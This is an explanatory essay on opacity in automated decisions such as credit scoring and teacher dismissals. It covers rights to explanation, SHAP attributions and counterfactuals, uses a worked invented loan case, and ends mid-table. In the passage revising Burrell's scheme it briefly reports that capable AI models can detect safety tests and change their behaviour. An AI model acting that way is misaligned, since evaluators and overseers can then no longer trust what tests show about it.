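# Transparency, decision logs and opacity in AI decision-making

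## What makes an AI decision opaque, and what could be disclosed about it?

Banks, employers and public authorities use computer systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job or a benefit. Each decision concerns an individual, the affected person, and usually involves two organisations: the provider, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it to decide. Oversight bodies are the regulators, courts, auditors and investigators with authority to examine the system and its users. A decision is opaque when someone with an interest in it cannot find out how or why the deployer reached it. People object to opacity largely because someone who does not know the grounds for a decision can hardly contest it, meaning challenge it on stated grounds before someone able to change it.

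Transparency is the usual remedy proposed for opacity. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, cite a count of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, in which transparency was the most common principle. They also point out that the term is broad. One report on "algorithmic transparency" that they discuss listed seven matters to address, only one of which concerned algorithms. The others were data, goals, outcomes, compliance, influence and usage.

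### Written rules and learned models

A programmer can write a rule to sort loan applicants. In a very simple example from Pasquale's *Data Access and AI Explainability* (2025), each applicant starts with 800 points and loses 25 for every late payment or credit inquiry on file at a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment histories and sells them to lenders. Anyone who has the rule can work out the score by hand and ask the programmer why a late payment loses an applicant 25 points rather than 10.

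To build a learned model, developers collect past cases with known outcomes, and a training procedure searches for a formula that fits them. Pasquale describes a hypothetical lender with 500 facts about each of 100,000 people, including the websites they visited, the food they bought and the music they played. Of these people, 80,000 repaid on time, 10,000 paid late and 10,000 defaulted. The lender's models sort new applicants by their resemblance to each group. The developers choose the data, the method and the measure of success, but they do not set the weight given to each fact, such as the music a person played.

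Some machine learning methods produce models that are easier to read than others. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, de Laat (2017) explains that a decision tree repeatedly splits past cases on the attribute that best separates, for example, defaulters from everyone else. A reader can follow the branches from top to bottom. To improve accuracy, however, developers often train hundreds of trees on different random samples of the data and use the majority decision, so no single tree accounts for the outcome. A neural network has layers of intermediate values between its inputs and output. An expert can inspect every connecting weight and still not know how much each input contributed.

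Pasquale illustrates why it is hard to explain a model's decisions. Suppose a model adds 10 points for each of an applicant's first three credit cards, subtracts 10 for each of the next three, and adds 10 for each of the three after that, but reverses all these effects for anyone who has lived at their address for less than six months. That rule has only two variables, so it can still be written down. If a model had hundreds of variables that modified one another, a complete statement of its rule would be of little use to an applicant.

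### Ana's loan application

Consider an invented lender that scores its applicants as follows:

score = 300 + 5 × income − 40 × missed payments − 2 × debt ratio

Income is in thousands of euros, and the debt ratio is the applicant's debts as a percentage of income. The lender refuses anyone who scores below 340. Ana has an income of 32, two missed payments on file and a debt ratio of 35. Her score is 300 + 160 − 80 − 70 = 310, so the lender refuses her. Ana does not know that one of the missed payments belongs to another person with the same name. With a correct file, she would have scored 350 and received the loan.

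Pasquale reports that the US Federal Trade Commission examined a large sample of credit reports in the early 2010s and found errors in at least 20 per cent of them. Correcting them changed the score of slightly more than one consumer in ten, and for about one in twenty the score moved by more than 25 points.

The formula stands in for a model too complex to read. It is deliberately simple so that anyone can check by arithmetic what Ana could and could not learn from a given disclosure. A real model might have hundreds of inputs and no readable form.

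### Three sources of opacity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell identified three reasons why people cannot understand what an algorithm does: deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical knowledge, and the complexity of the model. Each source of opacity requires a different remedy.

Secrecy is the simplest source of opacity. An organisation may understand its system but withhold the details to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming the rules. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Any reviewer with the right training could assess its statistical model, but the developer treats the method as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the method but allowed judges to keep using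 the tool, provided that the score came with written warnings and did not determine the sentence. The remedy for this kind of opacity is legal, either a duty to disclose or a right for auditors to inspect the system. Outsiders can also probe a secret system by varying the inputs and observing the outputs, although de Laat notes that this is laborious and yields only limited information.

Disclosure does not help people who cannot understand what they receive. If Ana's lender sent her thousands of lines of code, she would not understand its decision any better. Education is the long-term solution, but an applicant who has been refused a loan needs help sooner, for example from an expert who can interpret the material or from a plain-language translation.

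A recent German example suggests that people can struggle to understand a score even when its criteria are public. SCHUFA, a credit bureau with data on about 68 million people, describes its new score as "the world's first completely transparent score for creditworthiness checks". According to the law firm PwC Legal, twelve criteria have replaced about 250 data points. Consumers can add up their points for each criterion to get a score between 100 and 999. A record free of payment problems is worth 264 points. Even so, vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a review of complaints by the federation of German consumer organisations, describes people who could not tell why their rating had fallen and who received only general replies when they asked. Some of this confusion may come from the changeover, since the old and new scores are not comparable. The federation also chose especially striking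 cases, so they do not show how common the problem is. Many companies still used the old scores, so a consumer could study the new score and still be refused because of an old one. SCHUFA put the share of companies that had switched at about 25 per cent and expected about half of its customers to use the new score by the end of 2026.

Complexity is the hardest source of opacity to remove, because even experts cannot explain a complex model in understandable terms once they have it. De Laat describes two ways to address this. Developers can test a finished model to estimate how much each input contributed, or they can use only models that are readable from the start, such as short lists of if-then rules. Pasquale's blunter option is to keep inexplicable models out of regulated industries such as lending. Many models also change as new data arrive, so an accurate account of how a model worked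 in March may be wrong by June.

Later writers have revised Burrell's scheme. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) distinguishes "shallow" opacity, which concerns power, from "standard" opacity, which concerns the processing method, and "deep" opacity, which concerns the information in the data and how it holds up against new methods or additional data. Rost adds situations in which disclosure fails altogether. The most capable AI models can often detect a safety test and adjust their behaviour, so an evaluator with full access to such a model may still not know how it will act in use. When a company sets its own standards, runs its own tests and interprets the results, there is no outside overseer to receive the disclosure. Rost offers these categories as hypotheses, based on a single analyst's reading of six governance arrangements. Burrell's three sources seem sufficient for an ordinary credit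 score, but Rost's additions would start to matter if a lender gave its files to a general-purpose AI model.

### At which stage, and to whom?

Following the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, de Laat divides algorithmic decision-making into data collection, model building and the use of the model to decide. He also distinguishes between disclosure to oversight bodies, to affected people and to the general public. In his account, anyone calling for transparency has to specify what should be disclosed and to whom.

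Data collection here means gathering the cases from which developers build the model. An outsider might ask where the data came from and whether they suit the purpose. Pasquale's hypothetical lender, for example, uses arrest records, which partly reflect where the police chose to patrol. Questions about model building might include which methods the developers tried, how the model performed on cases held back from training, and what the developers did about bias.

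Data about the applicant enter only when the lender uses the model, and much can go wrong at that point. Pasquale's lender can find only 450 of its 500 facts about one applicant, so it fills in the other 50 from people who live within ten miles of her. It deletes a record of fifty visits to a newspaper's website in one day as a probable browser fault. It then runs five models, and four predict that she will repay on time. The fifth predicts default, and the lender refuses her because its policy excludes any applicant whom even one model predicts will default. Ana's problem also arises at this stage, because the stray missed payment would lead her lender to refuse her even if it had built its formula with great care from excellent data.

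De Laat warns against treating the stages as separable. An organisation cannot account for how it uses a model without describing how developers built it, which in turn requires describing the data.

Different recipients need different information. Yeung and Weller (2018) observe in *How is 'transparency' understood by legal scholars and the machine learning community?* that developers typically want to understand a whole system so that they can repair and improve it. An affected person may instead want to know how and why one particular decision was made, to judge whether it was accurate and fair. An oversight body often has to compare many decisions, for instance to check whether a lender treats comparable groups of applicants alike. Members of the public may want to debate whether a lender should use such a system at all. However, publishing everything would expose the personal data in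 the training set, which is one of de Laat's reasons for reserving full disclosure for oversight bodies.

### What can be disclosed

An organisation that agrees to be transparent about a decision could hand over any of the following.

| Disclosure | What it is | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Code and model | The program, and the rule or weights that it applies | The formula and the cut-off of 340 |
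| Data-access record | A record of which data about a person someone or something read, when, and for what purpose | An entry for the scoring system's reading of her credit file, with the date and the purpose |
| Explanation | An account of why the system gave a particular output | Two missed payments cost her 80 points and her debt ratio cost her 70 |
| Decision log | A time-ordered record, made during the decision, of its inputs, steps, outputs and human interventions | The arrival of her file, the score of 310, the comparison with 340, any action by an employee, the refusal |
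| Justification | An account of why the decision, or the rule behind it, is acceptable | Evidence that missed payments predict default, and that the lender may lawfully count them |

Many people understand "transparency" as access to the code. Yeung and Weller report that machine learning researchers increasingly use the term in that sense, for the ability to inspect a system's inner details, and use "interpretability" for a person's ability to understand why the system produced a particular output. Inspection has limits even for experts. Unfair results tend to emerge from the interaction between the training data and the learning procedure, and Larsson and Heintz consider it very unlikely that a review of the code alone would identify them.

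A data-access record is also narrower than what lawyers often mean by "data access". Pasquale uses the phrase to mean a person's ability to inspect and copy the data an organisation holds about them, and contrasts it with explainability, the ability to demand meaningful information about how the organisation used those data. A data-access record covers only the data a system read, and an organisation may hold a great deal of information about Ana that its scoring system never read.

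Pasquale sets out four explanations that his hypothetical lender might give an applicant, each fuller than the last. In the first, the lender tells her only that it used machine learning to process her file. In the second, it mentions the five models and admits that it attributed some of the data to her. In the third, it discloses that a single model predicted default and that company policy made this decisive. In the fourth, it lists what counted against her: too many visits to websites that it classed as "unserious", too much highly processed food, and not voting in the last three elections. It also explains how it cleaned her data, and only with this fourth explanation could she work out that the deleted newspaper visits might have helped her. All four explanations are true, so a right to "an explanation" does little to determine how much a lender must disclose.

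The lender's systems write a decision log as the decision proceeds, while an explanation usually comes afterwards. Ana's log would contain the number of missed payments used in the formula, but on its own it would not explain why each one deducts 40 points.

An explanation is necessary to justify a decision in law, but it is not sufficient. Yeung and Weller write that the explanation must also meet legal criteria. The decision-maker must have had the authority to decide and must not have considered forbidden factors. Public officials must also have followed the required procedure and reached a result within legal bounds.

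Several of the complaints that vzbv collected concern this difference. "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" asked a consumer in Hesse, complaining about the weight that the new SCHUFA score gives to housing history. A 22-year-old in Saxony objected that the score treats the ordinary circumstances of being young as signs of risk. Both knew which criteria they objected to and wanted a reason to accept them, which a more detailed breakdown of the points would not have provided. Ana's lender might well have such a reason for its formula, and could explain her 310 points accurately. Its refusal would still be unjustified, because it counts someone else's missed payment against her.

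## Why would opacity be wrong, and is it worse in a machine than in a person?

Ana's lender refused her because it counted another person's missed payment against her, a mistake few people would defend. It is harder to say whether the lender also wrongs her by keeping its reasons secret, and whether secrecy would wrong an applicant in the same way if the lender had good reason to refuse her. Philosophers who defend a moral right to explanation think it would, at least when the stakes are high. Their claim is about what deployers owe people, whatever the law currently requires.

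Showing that people have a right to explanations is harder than showing that explanations are useful, because a right imposes a duty on somebody else. Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, borrows three conditions from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A right must protect an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only a burden that nobody could reasonably refuse to bear. Most of the dispute is about the last two conditions.

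### The argument from self-advocacy

Vredenburgh takes one of her main examples from the public schools of Washington, DC, which dismissed teachers partly on the basis of scores from a complex proprietary model called IMPACT. The teachers could find no one to explain why they had lost their jobs. One of their colleagues, Sarah Bax, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure that it was unable to explain. Vredenburgh's argument runs roughly as follows:

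1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy, meaning the ability to put their interests to decision-makers and to pursue those interests within an institution's rules.
2. Opacity threatens this interest in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, such as courts, employers and lenders.
3. People need explanations to protect the interest, and other kinds of information do not work as well.
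4. Decision-makers can provide suitable explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. Decision-makers in these institutions therefore owe people explanations.

Self-advocacy includes having a say in the rules, planning one's life to meet them, and getting mistakes corrected. Vredenburgh matches these abilities to two types of explanation. A rule-based normative explanation states the rule and the main reasons in its favour. Ana's lender might tell her that it deducts 40 points for each missed payment because people who have missed payments default more often, and she could then dispute the rule or how the lender applied it. A rule-based causal explanation helps people plan. It states the rule and what generally causes the result the rule rewards, which here means what makes borrowers more likely to repay. Vredenburgh means causes across a whole population, not the history of one decision. Such an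 explanation encourages applicants to become better borrowers, whereas a list of the signs a model looks for would encourage them to imitate those signs.

Evidence of wrongdoing may not help people who can't interpret it, although a critic might say that such evidence is enough and less burdensome to provide. Kyle Behm applied for low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer turned him down. The applications included personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father used the score to file a discrimination complaint. But his father was a retired lawyer, and Vredenburgh thinks most people in Behm's position would not have known what to make of the score. Someone who learns that she lost a job because of her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer was treating it as a sign of trustworthiness, or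 that it is a doubtful sign.

The cost of explanations is a more serious problem. Simple explanations may leave out what matters, while accurate ones may be too complicated for most people to use. Tailoring an explanation to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh answers that decision-makers owe people only a high-level description of their rules and free access to experts who can help them use it, much as caseworkers do in a welfare office. An Australian government system for detecting welfare overpayments shows how this could work. It estimated people's fortnightly income by spreading their yearly income evenly across the year, so it sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners publicised the method, recipients could correct mistakes without a detailed account of their own case.

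That example works because the fault was in the rule. Ana's lender has a sound rule but wrong data about her. A general description of the formula might prompt her to ask how many missed payments the lender had counted, but she would find the mistake only if she could also see the data. Wrong data is a common reason for contesting a decision, and Vredenburgh's right is too limited to help with it unless the free expert can see the file.

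Some evidence suggests that people see explanations as a way to contest decisions. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," said an American participant in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study of attitudes to automated decisions. Another said an explanation might show you that you had no reason to appeal, which would also save the deployer work.

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that opacity does a harm that greater accuracy would not remove. For Vaassen, a system is opaque when people cannot grasp what causes its outputs. People who cannot grasp these causes cannot use them. He imagines a government that sends all its job applications through a system called GOV-1, which selects candidates more reliably than any rival and has no problematic bias. Officials might even let applicants have their results checked by another system. But if nobody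 can find out which facts about a candidate affect the result, a student who hopes for a government job does not know which degree to take or which skills to practise.

### The argument from trust

Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, start from informed consent. People who hand over their data agree to its use based on what the company says it will do. A company that uses a learned model cannot fully say this in advance, because the model may draw unexpected inferences and may change as new data arrive. Kim and Routledge argue that consent is then incomplete unless the company also gives people grounds to trust it about what it cannot foresee. They add that being ready to explain afterwards is a unique way to give people those grounds. If both claims are right, a company that relies on people's consent owes them explanations after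 the fact.

One of Kim and Routledge's examples is the Apple Card, launched in 2019 with Goldman Sachs. Jamie Heinemeier Hansson's husband received a credit limit twenty times higher than hers, although the couple filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Customer service blamed the algorithm, and the bank said it did not base decisions on gender. Kim and Routledge think someone in her position has a right to a "remedial" explanation, a specific and intelligible account of what happened and why. They would also give "updating" explanations to people who have suffered no harm, such as a jobseeker deciding whether to keep trusting a job search engine.

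The argument is most convincing for services that people choose. Kim and Routledge accept that a right to explanation loses much of its basis where consent is unnecessary, and a court or a tax authority does not need consent. Ana's consent to a credit check means little if every lender requires one. Explanation also may not be the only way to build trust. People trust airlines largely because of inspections and liability rules, and passengers do not expect an account of each flight. If audits and compensation could reassure Ana equally well, the argument from trust would support those measures instead.

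### Teachers dismissed on a score

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them*, make a different complaint about IMPACT. They argue that an action is permissible only if it conforms to principles that each person subject to it could reasonably endorse. The Washington schools dismissed teachers with scores in roughly the bottom 2 per cent in 2010 and roughly the bottom 5 per cent in 2011. According to Rubel and colleagues, teachers could not reasonably endorse these dismissals because the scores were unreliable, depended on matters outside their responsibility and could end their careers. A system may also fail the test by burdening some groups unfairly.

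IMPACT relied heavily on an estimate of how much each teacher contributed to pupils' test results. The American Statistical Association has warned that most studies attribute only about 1 to 14 per cent of the variation in test scores to teachers. Teachers cannot control the effects of poverty on a child's results, and in the city's poorest ward 88 per cent of pupils came from low-income families, compared with nearly a quarter in the wealthiest. Alyson Perschke, who taught fourth grade, did so well in classroom observations that her evaluators asked to film her as an example, yet the estimate pulled her overall rating down to average. Houston's schools used a similar system and refused to correct clerical errors in it, because they would have had to rerun the analysis for the whole district and change other teachers' scores.

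These are powerful objections, but they concern the quality of the system rather than its opacity. If Washington had published all of IMPACT's code, the scores would have been just as unreliable. A secret system might avoid all these objections if it were sound and measured only what teachers controlled. On its own, then, the argument supports a duty to use good systems.

Rubel and colleagues argue separately that people can have a claim to information, partly by discussing a mistake much like the one in Ana's file. The Red Cross rejected Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, for a job because a background-check company had confused her with a woman of the same name in Illinois who faced a drugs charge. Taylor later found at least ten other companies with inaccurate reports about her, and she had to know where the error came from to limit the damage. Rubel and colleagues think a person has a claim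 to information about a system that has restricted what she can do in an important part of her life, if the information would help her correct or mitigate the effects. They consider the claim stronger when the system purports to judge her own conduct and contains errors. They also think she has a claim to have false data corrected, which several companies in Taylor's case had resisted or refused to do.

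Rubel and colleagues also argue that people can have a claim to information they cannot act on. A lie can wrong someone by distorting her understanding of her own life, even if knowing the truth would not have changed what she did. They argue that withholding important information can wrong her for the same reason. This would give Ana a claim to know why the lender refused her even if she never intended to borrow again. The principle is broad, and they allow that other considerations may outweigh it.

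### Publicity of aims and standards

An organisation could also account for its system as a whole. *Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) proposes that it publish the system's goal, how its developers made that goal measurable, and the results of their tests. Ana's lender might state that its system is meant to limit defaults, that a loan counts as defaulted after three months without payment, and that the system's predictions were wrong for a certain percentage of past borrowers.

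Loi and colleagues argue that the morally most important properties of a system emerge only over many decisions. An invented example from Rubel and colleagues, based on the controversy over the reoffending tool COMPAS, supports them. In it, 300 defendants are Black and 150 are white. In each group, four in five of the people rated high risk go on to reoffend, so the rating means the same for both. But the tool wrongly rates 40 Black defendants (about 13 per cent) and 10 white defendants (about 7 per cent) as high risk. An accurate explanation of any one defendant's rating would not reveal that difference.

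Loi and colleagues conclude from this that if an organisation consistently uses a system with justifiable aims that performs well enough, all its decisions are justified, including those based on incorrect predictions. This seems defensible for an applicant who would have repaid but closely resembles people who did not, because no method of prediction can avoid every such error. It is much less persuasive in Ana's case, where the lender could have had the right data. Publicity would let a regulator or the public judge the lender's policy, but Ana would still not know about the mistake in her file. Loi and colleagues deliberately take the standpoint of society, so they defend a duty to the public.

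### The case against a right

Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) argue that people's interest in self-advocacy cannot support a general right to explanation. An explanation serves self-advocacy only if it is reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that others can check it independently. In some settings, decision-makers cannot set their criteria beforehand and have to discover them. Cordasco and Véliz argue that reliability and verifiability conflict with accuracy in these settings, so a duty to give full explanations would systematically lower the quality of decisions.

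An experienced panel choosing a head of research may notice signs of promise that its members cannot put into words. If they had to defend every choice with reasons that an outsider could check, they would probably fall back on publications and years of service, and might choose worse. A lender faces a similar problem if its best model combines hundreds of variables and it has to use a cruder one that it can explain.

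How widely the objection applies depends on how many decisions are open-ended in this way. A benefits office applies criteria that a legislature has already written, so the conflict may hardly arise. Lending falls in between, because the lender knows it wants repayment but has to discover what predicts it. Vredenburgh would let the lender decide with a complex model and explain with simpler rules, which preserves accuracy but makes the explanations only approximately true. The objection is hardest to escape here, because an applicant who follows approximate rules may be refused again. Where decisions involve serious harms or things people are entitled to, Vredenburgh would rule out systems that give people no chance to learn how to comply, even if those systems are more accurate. The two sides therefore disagree about whether better decisions overall can make up for a person's inability to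 respond to the decision about her. Cordasco and Véliz still think that legality, fairness and trust can each justify a full explanation where self-advocacy cannot.

Alex London's argument from medicine, which Taylor (2023) discusses along with Vaassen in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, also puts results first. Doctors often recommend treatments with strong evidence that they work, even when nobody fully understands how. If trials show that a drug saves lives, patients would die while doctors waited to learn how it works. London concludes that demanding explanations of all automated clinical decisions is misguided, since accuracy can matter more.

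Lending differs from medicine in ways that weaken the comparison. A doctor and patient usually want the same result, and the patient can decline the treatment. Trials also show what happens to people who do not receive it. A lender sees whether its borrowers repay but does not normally learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its accuracy is least certain for the applicants most likely to complain. Even in medicine, some participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* worried that unexplained stroke diagnoses would slow progress because doctors could not learn from them.

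Taylor doubts that deployers could supply the explanations that people want. Suppose a bank's automated system refuses someone a mortgage because she has no long-term loan history. To judge whether this is fair, she needs to know why loan history counts, since it may indicate responsible borrowing or may only be correlated with affluence. But Taylor thinks asking a machine for its reasons makes no more sense than blaming a tree for dropping a branch on a car. With complex models, it may be impossible even to establish which factors made the difference. Providing full explanations would also subject banks, hospitals and governments to far more scrutiny than they have ever faced. Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, so that a consistent pattern of favouring the rich would be enough to warrant action.

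Some of this difficulty disappears if the applicant asks the bank, because somebody there decided to predict repayment and to include loan history, and can say why. Taylor considers whether a system might have reasons by proxy, through the company that uses it, and replies that companies often hide those reasons too. But that is ordinary secrecy, which a duty to disclose could end. A review of outcomes would also do little for Ana, since it could show that her lender predicts well and treats comparable groups alike without uncovering the stray missed payment. Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can protect individual autonomy.

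In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that the most popular versions of this right are superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to secure what people want from them. They grant that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. The Federal Trade Commission's study of credit reports showed that mistakes in credit files are not rare, but Ana could have found hers by inspecting her file, without an explanation of the formula. The frequency of such mistakes therefore supports a right to see one's data more than a right to an explanation.

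Rights can also burden the people who hold them. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to information gives people only the illusion of a remedy. They would keep individual rights but give more attention to other measures, such as impact assessments and agencies that act on users' behalf. Vredenburgh's free experts would meet part of this objection, if someone pays for them. Lara (2025), in *Personal autonomy as an ethical foundation for opaque algorithmic decision systems*, argues that even respect for autonomy leaves some flexibility in the demand for transparency, so a lack of explanation may sometimes be justified.

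### Which arguments give Ana a claim of her own?

Vaassen's GOV-1 suggests a way to sort the arguments. Some would require Ana's lender to disclose something to her even if an independent auditor had confirmed that its model was accurate and fair and its files were correct.

| Argument | What the lender would still owe | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Self-advocacy | Its rules, the reasons for them and what helps people to meet them | Each applicant |
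| Trust | An account of how it used the person's data | Each person on whose consent it relies |
| Reasonable endorsement | Nothing more, if the system is sound and its burdens are fair | Nobody |
| Claims to information | What the person needs to cope with the decision or understand it | Each person whom it seriously affects |
| Design publicity | Its aims, measures and test results | The public and regulators |
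| Judging by outcomes | Evidence of its results | Whoever evaluates the system |

Self-advocacy is the best foundation for a right to explanations from lenders and public authorities, because it depends neither on consent nor on the system's being faulty, though it does not justify a complete account of every decision. The arguments from reasonable endorsement, outcomes and medicine support reliable systems, and they favour explanations only where explanations make systems more reliable. Lenders still have a practical reason to give explanations, since no lender has flawless files and an applicant who knows the grounds of a decision may spot an error that the auditor missed. A lender that found a better way to catch errors would no longer have that reason, but the argument from self-advocacy would still apply to it.

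### Are human decision-makers any less opaque?

People cannot see inside a loan officer's head either. As Vaassen reports, Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that human beings and bureaucracies can be as complex and mysterious as algorithms. A rejected job applicant may hear that her references were unconvincing, which tells her something about what the panel believed and wanted but nothing about what went on in its members' brains. Insisting on seeing a machine's inner workings would apply a double standard. Some participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* reasoned similarly, saying that they did not need an explanation from a machine because they would not require one from a person in the same situation.

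Vaassen agrees that full access to a system's workings is too much to ask, but he does not think deployers can simply copy the human standard, because many philosophers deny that current AI systems have beliefs or aims to report. He proposes asking of both human and AI decisions which facts about the applicant caused the result and how changing them would have altered it. The quality of her references can explain a rejection in this way whether a panel or a program assessed them.

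This fits the "symmetry thesis", the view that people have no special right to an explanation merely because a machine made the decision. Their claim to one depends on how seriously a decision they do not understand affects their ability to deliberate about their lives, and a human official's decision can affect it just as badly. Vredenburgh's argument also applies to both people and machines. It opens with the example of Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest and execute Josef K. without ever telling him the charge. Cordasco and Véliz find the conflict between explanation and accuracy in human decisions as well as in AI.

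The same principles can still lead to different duties for people and machines. Rubel and colleagues point out that people have long practice in interpreting other people and may lack comparable rules of thumb for algorithms. Günther and Kasirzadeh, whom Taylor cites, go further, arguing that automated systems should meet a higher standard of transparency than people. Vredenburgh thinks algorithms should face requirements at least as strict as those for people, partly because explanations of algorithms can take fewer resources to produce.

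Automation can also remove the person who used to explain decisions. When Indiana piloted automated decisions on welfare eligibility, applicants received denial notices that cited a "failure to cooperate". Before, they could have called a caseworker to ask which document or signature was missing. Under the new system, a state senator complained, they had no one to call. Opacity also matters more when many organisations rely on the same system. Vredenburgh notes that a personal explanation of any one set of criteria is less important when banks use several different credit-scoring models. If every lender in Ana's town bought the same opaque model, she would have nowhere else to apply and no way to learn what to change.

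The philosopher Uwe Peters objects to the comparison because people who give reasons for a decision often go on to regulate their own conduct to fit those reasons. A loan officer who tells Ana that he refused her for two missed payments has put himself under some pressure to refuse the next applicant with two, and his colleagues can hold him to it. Even if his explanation is a poor account of what went on in his head, it may still make his later decisions more predictable. A program that generates an explanation of a model's output does not constrain the model's later outputs in this way.

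The strength of this reply depends on how often people act consistently with the reasons they give, and they do not always do so. A lender could also make the missing commitment itself by promising to apply its stated reasons to later applicants and to overrule the model when its decisions depart from them. Without that promise, an applicant who reads a machine's explanation as she would a person's will expect a consistency that nobody has committed to.

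## What can an explanation of a model's reasoning tell the person it concerns?

A lender can explain a refusal in three main ways. It can use a model that people can read, calculate how much each fact about the applicant contributed to the score, or look for a change to the applicant's file that would have reversed the decision. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what actually produced the output, not just a plausible reason for it. Any of these methods could give Ana a faithful explanation, but some would make it much easier for her to notice that one of the missed payments is not hers.

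### Models that people can read

Ana's lender already uses a readable model. If the lender sent her the formula with her own figures filled in, the explanation would match the model exactly, because the formula is the model. She could repeat the calculation and see that it had counted two missed payments, when she might remember only one.

How readable a model is depends on the reader. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) treats logistic regression as understandable, but a reader still needs some mathematics to follow how it turns a weighted sum like Ana's score into a probability. According to research that Górski cites, banks tend to prefer simple models that are accurate enough, mainly because their own staff can check and improve them, though customers may see none of this.

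### Dividing the score among the inputs

Developers can test a model from outside even if nobody can read it. One way is feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit or blame for the output. One of the most popular methods is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It treats the inputs as players on a team and uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings when each player's contribution depends on who else is playing.

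Suppose the average applicant at Ana's lender has an income of 40, half a missed payment and a debt ratio of 30. That gives a score of 420, which is 110 more than Ana's. We can find how much each figure contributes to the difference by starting with the average applicant and replacing each figure with Ana's.

| Input | Average applicant | Ana | Calculation | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
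| Income | 40 | 32 | 5 × (32 − 40) | −40 |
| Missed payments | 0.5 | 2 | −40 × (2 − 0.5) | −60 |
| Debt ratio | 30 | 35 | −2 × (35 − 30) | −10 |
| Total | | | | −110 |

The order in which the figures change makes no difference here, but it might in a more complicated model. If the lender deducted a further 30 points from anyone with both more than one missed payment and a debt ratio above 33, Ana's score would be 280. The penalty would appear only once both her missed payments and her debt ratio had been entered, so whichever went in second would seem to have caused it.

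The Shapley value deals with this by averaging over every possible order. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the formula, which for input j among n inputs is:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out j, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of inputs in the group. The term v(S) is the expected score when the inputs in S have the person's own values and the others do not. The first bracket is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the group S comes before j, and the second is the change in the expected score when j joins the group.

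Ana's three inputs can be added in six orders. Under the lender's real formula, her missed payments lower the score by 60 points in all six, so their share is −60. With the extra penalty, and the average applicant's values used for inputs not yet added, the missed payments trigger the penalty in three orders and the debt ratio triggers it in the other three. Half of the 30-point penalty therefore goes to each of these two inputs, making the shares −75 for missed payments and −25 for debt, while income stays at −40. The shares add up to the new gap of 140 points, as Shapley shares always do. The rule also gives equal shares to inputs that contribute equally, and nothing to an input that never affects the result.

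These shares are easy to misread. Under the formula with the penalty, Ana would gain 90 points by bringing her missed payments down to the average, because the whole penalty would disappear. From the shares, she might think she would gain only 75.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse case in a model that predicts heart disease. It plots the SHAP values for age of one patient and the 50 most similar patients. The values rose with age, so a doctor would naturally conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were older. But when the researchers raised the patient's age and held every other input fixed, the predicted risk fell. Changing the age had probably also changed the shares of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, which the plot for age did not include.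 An attribution reliably shows the effect of changing an input only if the model is additive, meaning that it sums a separate contribution from each input. Ana's real formula is additive, but many learned models are not.

### Why attributions disagree

Even with Ana's simple formula, two faithful attributions can differ depending on whom she is compared with, so she can't judge an attribution without knowing the comparison. Her lender could truthfully tell her that her debt ratio lowered her score by 70 points (2 × 35) compared with someone who has no debts, or by 10 compared with the average applicant. Suppose the lender instead compared her with an applicant who has an income of 45, one missed payment and a debt ratio of 30. That applicant scores 425, and Ana's shortfall of 115 splits into 65 for income, 40 for missed payments and 10 for debt, which makes income look like her main problem.

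Methods also differ in what they measure. LIME, another common method, feeds the model many slightly altered versions of a person's data and fits a simple formula to the outputs. The weights in that formula describe how sensitive the model is to small changes in that person's data, rather than a share of the gap to the average. Krishna and colleagues described such conflicts as "the disagreement problem" in 2022, and Günther and colleagues count that study among those advising against explanation methods in high-stakes settings. The quality of explanations may also differ between groups. Popoola and Sheppard cite a 2020 study that found it systematically lower for demographic minorities.

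### Searching for the smallest change

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the output to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the method in 2017, and it has become the standard way to advise people whom a model has refused. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define a counterfactual as a point close to the person's data that receives a different decision. Finding one is a search:

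minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to d(x′) ≠ d(x)

Here x is the applicant's file, x′ is an altered file, d is the decision and ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the files. The lender only has to run the model repeatedly, so it can use the method on a model that nobody understands. In practice, most programs find a close file rather than the closest one.

Ana needs 30 more points, and she could have got them in several ways.

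| Change to Ana's file | New score |
|---|---|
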